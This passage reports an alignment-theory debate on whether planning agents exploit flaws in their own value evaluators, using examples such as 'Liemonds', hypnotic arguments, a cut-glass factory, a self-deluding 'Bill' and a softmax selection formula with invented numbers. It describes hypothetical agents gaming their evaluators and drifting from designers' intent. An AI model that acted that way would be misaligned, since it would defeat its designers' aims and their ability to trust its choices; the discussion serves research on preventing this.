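In early 2023 the dispute resumed on the same forum, when someone asked why an AI's safety properties should have to withstand adversarial inputs. They argued that a public chatbot has users who try to break it, but an AI has nothing malicious inside it trying to defeat its own alignment.

One participant answered that planning can exploit the evaluator without any malice, because a tree search guided by a value network looks for whatever that network rates highest, including anything it overrates. The participant imagined "Liemonds", cheap objects that the agent's values can't distinguish from diamonds. In this example, a reflective agent would decline to simulate a manipulative superintelligence, as Turner said, but it would still compare making diamonds with making Liemonds, notice that it could make far more Liemonds, and choose those.

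An opponent asked why the agent would ever think of Liemonds. The agent got its rewards from real diamonds during training, the opponent argued, so it learned to think about what leads to diamonds. If it asks how to get some, it will learn about mines and jewellers. Getting Liemonds takes a different process, which it would look for only if its goal were to maximise its own diamond score. The opponent compared this to a network that generates realistic faces. If you generate 10,000 images with it and keep the five that a face detector scores highest, you should still get faces, even though the detector would score some kinds of meaningless noise higher.

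The first participant thought this underestimated a capable agent. An agent that can think of opening a print shop to make money can also think of counterfeiting. People, too, apply their values to cases very different from the ones they learned them from. Someone who learned to value saving lives from ordinary emergencies may come to favour freezing people's heads so that computers can simulate them later.

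The two did agree about one design, an agent that chooses a whole future history h with probability

P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) / Σ exp(U(h′)/T)

where U is the agent's utility function, the sum runs over all possible histories and a lower T makes the choice stricter. Such an agent needs a U that is right everywhere. What they disagreed about was whether realistic agents resemble it, and a small change to the formula shows what is at stake. Let q(h) be the chance that the agent's habits of thought propose a history in the first place, and multiply each exponential by it. Suppose that real diamonds score 3 and Liemonds score 8, and that the agent thinks of Liemonds once for every million times it thinks of diamonds.

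With invented numbers and T = 1, Liemonds gain a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and the agent chooses them about 0.015% of the time. With T = 0.25, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the agent chooses them 99.8% of the time. The first participant's argument relies on strict selection and the opponent's on a tiny q, and either effect can dominate. Greater intelligence probably raises q, because a better model of the world lets an agent think of more kinds of plan. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* also warns that an agent that gets good at planning for a few outcomes might unlearn its older habits, which would make a small error in its few remaining goals matter much more.

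In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended a more relaxed standard, under which an AI's concepts may be alien (diverging from human concepts on strange inputs) as long as they are reliable enough on the inputs that matter for safety. An image classifier that labels static as a cheetah can still sort holiday photographs well. This seems right as far as it goes, and it is a good reason not to infer disaster from the mere existence of adversarial inputs. But for an agent that plans, the inputs that matter include the plans it generates. A concept of harm that works on every plan an AI now considers may fail on the plans it considers after ten times as much search. Carlsmith's standard is therefore harder to meet when an AI searches for the best possible future than when it follows instructions within a limited range of options.

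### What the agent itself could recognise as an error

Turner's argument depends on the agent wanting to avoid errors in its own evaluations. An agent may be unable to want this unless something in it represents them as errors. Shah made this point with the simplest case, an agent that picks the highest-rated plan and has no thoughts about its ratings. This agent can't regard a rating as mistaken because it has nothing to compare the rating with. A person could call the rating mistaken, but only by their own standard.

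Vivek Hebbar, another participant, suggested a possible missing piece. Suppose the agent is loyal to an ideal utility function, and its evaluator is a rough attempt to approximate it. The agent could use the evaluator to rate the plan "search widely and do whatever the evaluator rates highest". If the evaluator accounts for being only an approximation, it can predict that such a search would find plans it overrates, and give the plan a low rating. For the same reason, it would give a high rating to replacing itself with a more accurate evaluator.

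This works, but it assumes that the agent has an ideal to be loyal to. One commenter objected that people distrust their own judgement without any idea of what their ideal utility function is, because they have done things they regret and have watched others do things that were obviously crazy. Turner also rejected the ideal, holding that a person's values consist entirely of shards.

A weaker assumption may be enough. Another commenter distinguished how good a plan looks beforehand from how good it turns out to be, as when someone orders coffee on a friend's advice and finds it disgusting. Let F be the rating that the agent gives a plan in advance. Let H be the rating that its present values would give the actual result, accurately described, and let V be what the designers wanted. Then

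F − V = (F − H) + (H − V)

The first part is the agent's error, judged by its own values. The second is the difference between those values and the designers'. The three plans below again use invented numbers.

| Plan | Rating in advance (F) | Rating of the actual result (H) | Real diamonds (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a small mine | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Follow a hypnotic argument | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Build a cut-glass factory | 50 | 50 | 0 |

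An agent that simply takes the highest rating follows the hypnotic argument. A reflective agent can avoid the argument without any notion of an ideal if it treats F as an estimate of H and has learned from experience that its estimates for strange and wonderful plans tend to be far too high. It then builds the glass factory instead. This illustrates Byrnes's objection numerically, because reflection has removed the agent's error in forecasting but not its error in valuing.

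H has to use the agent's present values and an accurate description of the result. An agent that cared instead about its later verdict would want the hypnotic argument to keep working, like an agent using Ring and Orseau's delusion box. Turner described such an agent, a man called Bill who wants only to believe that he has diamonds and studies neuroscience to delude himself better. Shah pointed out that even Bill can worry about errors. For instance, he might hesitate to put electrodes in his brain in case the person who ended up feeling satisfied wasn't really him. So a concern for accuracy doesn't distinguish value-child from a grader-optimiser, though they differ in what they want to be accurate about.

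An agent might also avoid bad plans without representing them as errors. If training made it uninterested in plans of a certain kind, it would pass them over out of habit, which is how many of Turner's candy influences work. But the habit would cover only the kinds of plans that training taught the agent to ignore, so a new sort of hypnotic argument might not trigger it. To avoid errors nobody anticipated, the agent would need something more general, such as the comparison between F and H.

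Even this comparison can't always be made. Shah imagined a diamond-making AI that finds a cheaper process that leaves impurities in the stones. With fleets of factories, a saving of 0.001% is enormous, so the AI has to decide how impure a stone can be and still be a diamond. More information about the stones won't help, because the AI already knows exactly what they are made of. If its values don't cover the case, H is undefined, and the AI could decide correctly only by consulting something beyond those values, such as what its designers intended.

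One could look for these differences by giving an agent evidence that the hypnotic argument would leave it with no diamonds and that its designers never wanted glass, then seeing which plans it drops. A grader-optimiser that believed all this evidence would keep the argument, since the argument still gets the highest grade. An agent like value-child would drop the argument and, if it values glass, keep the factory. To drop the factory as well, it would have to care about what its designers meant, and being good at avoiding its own mistakes doesn't make it care about that.
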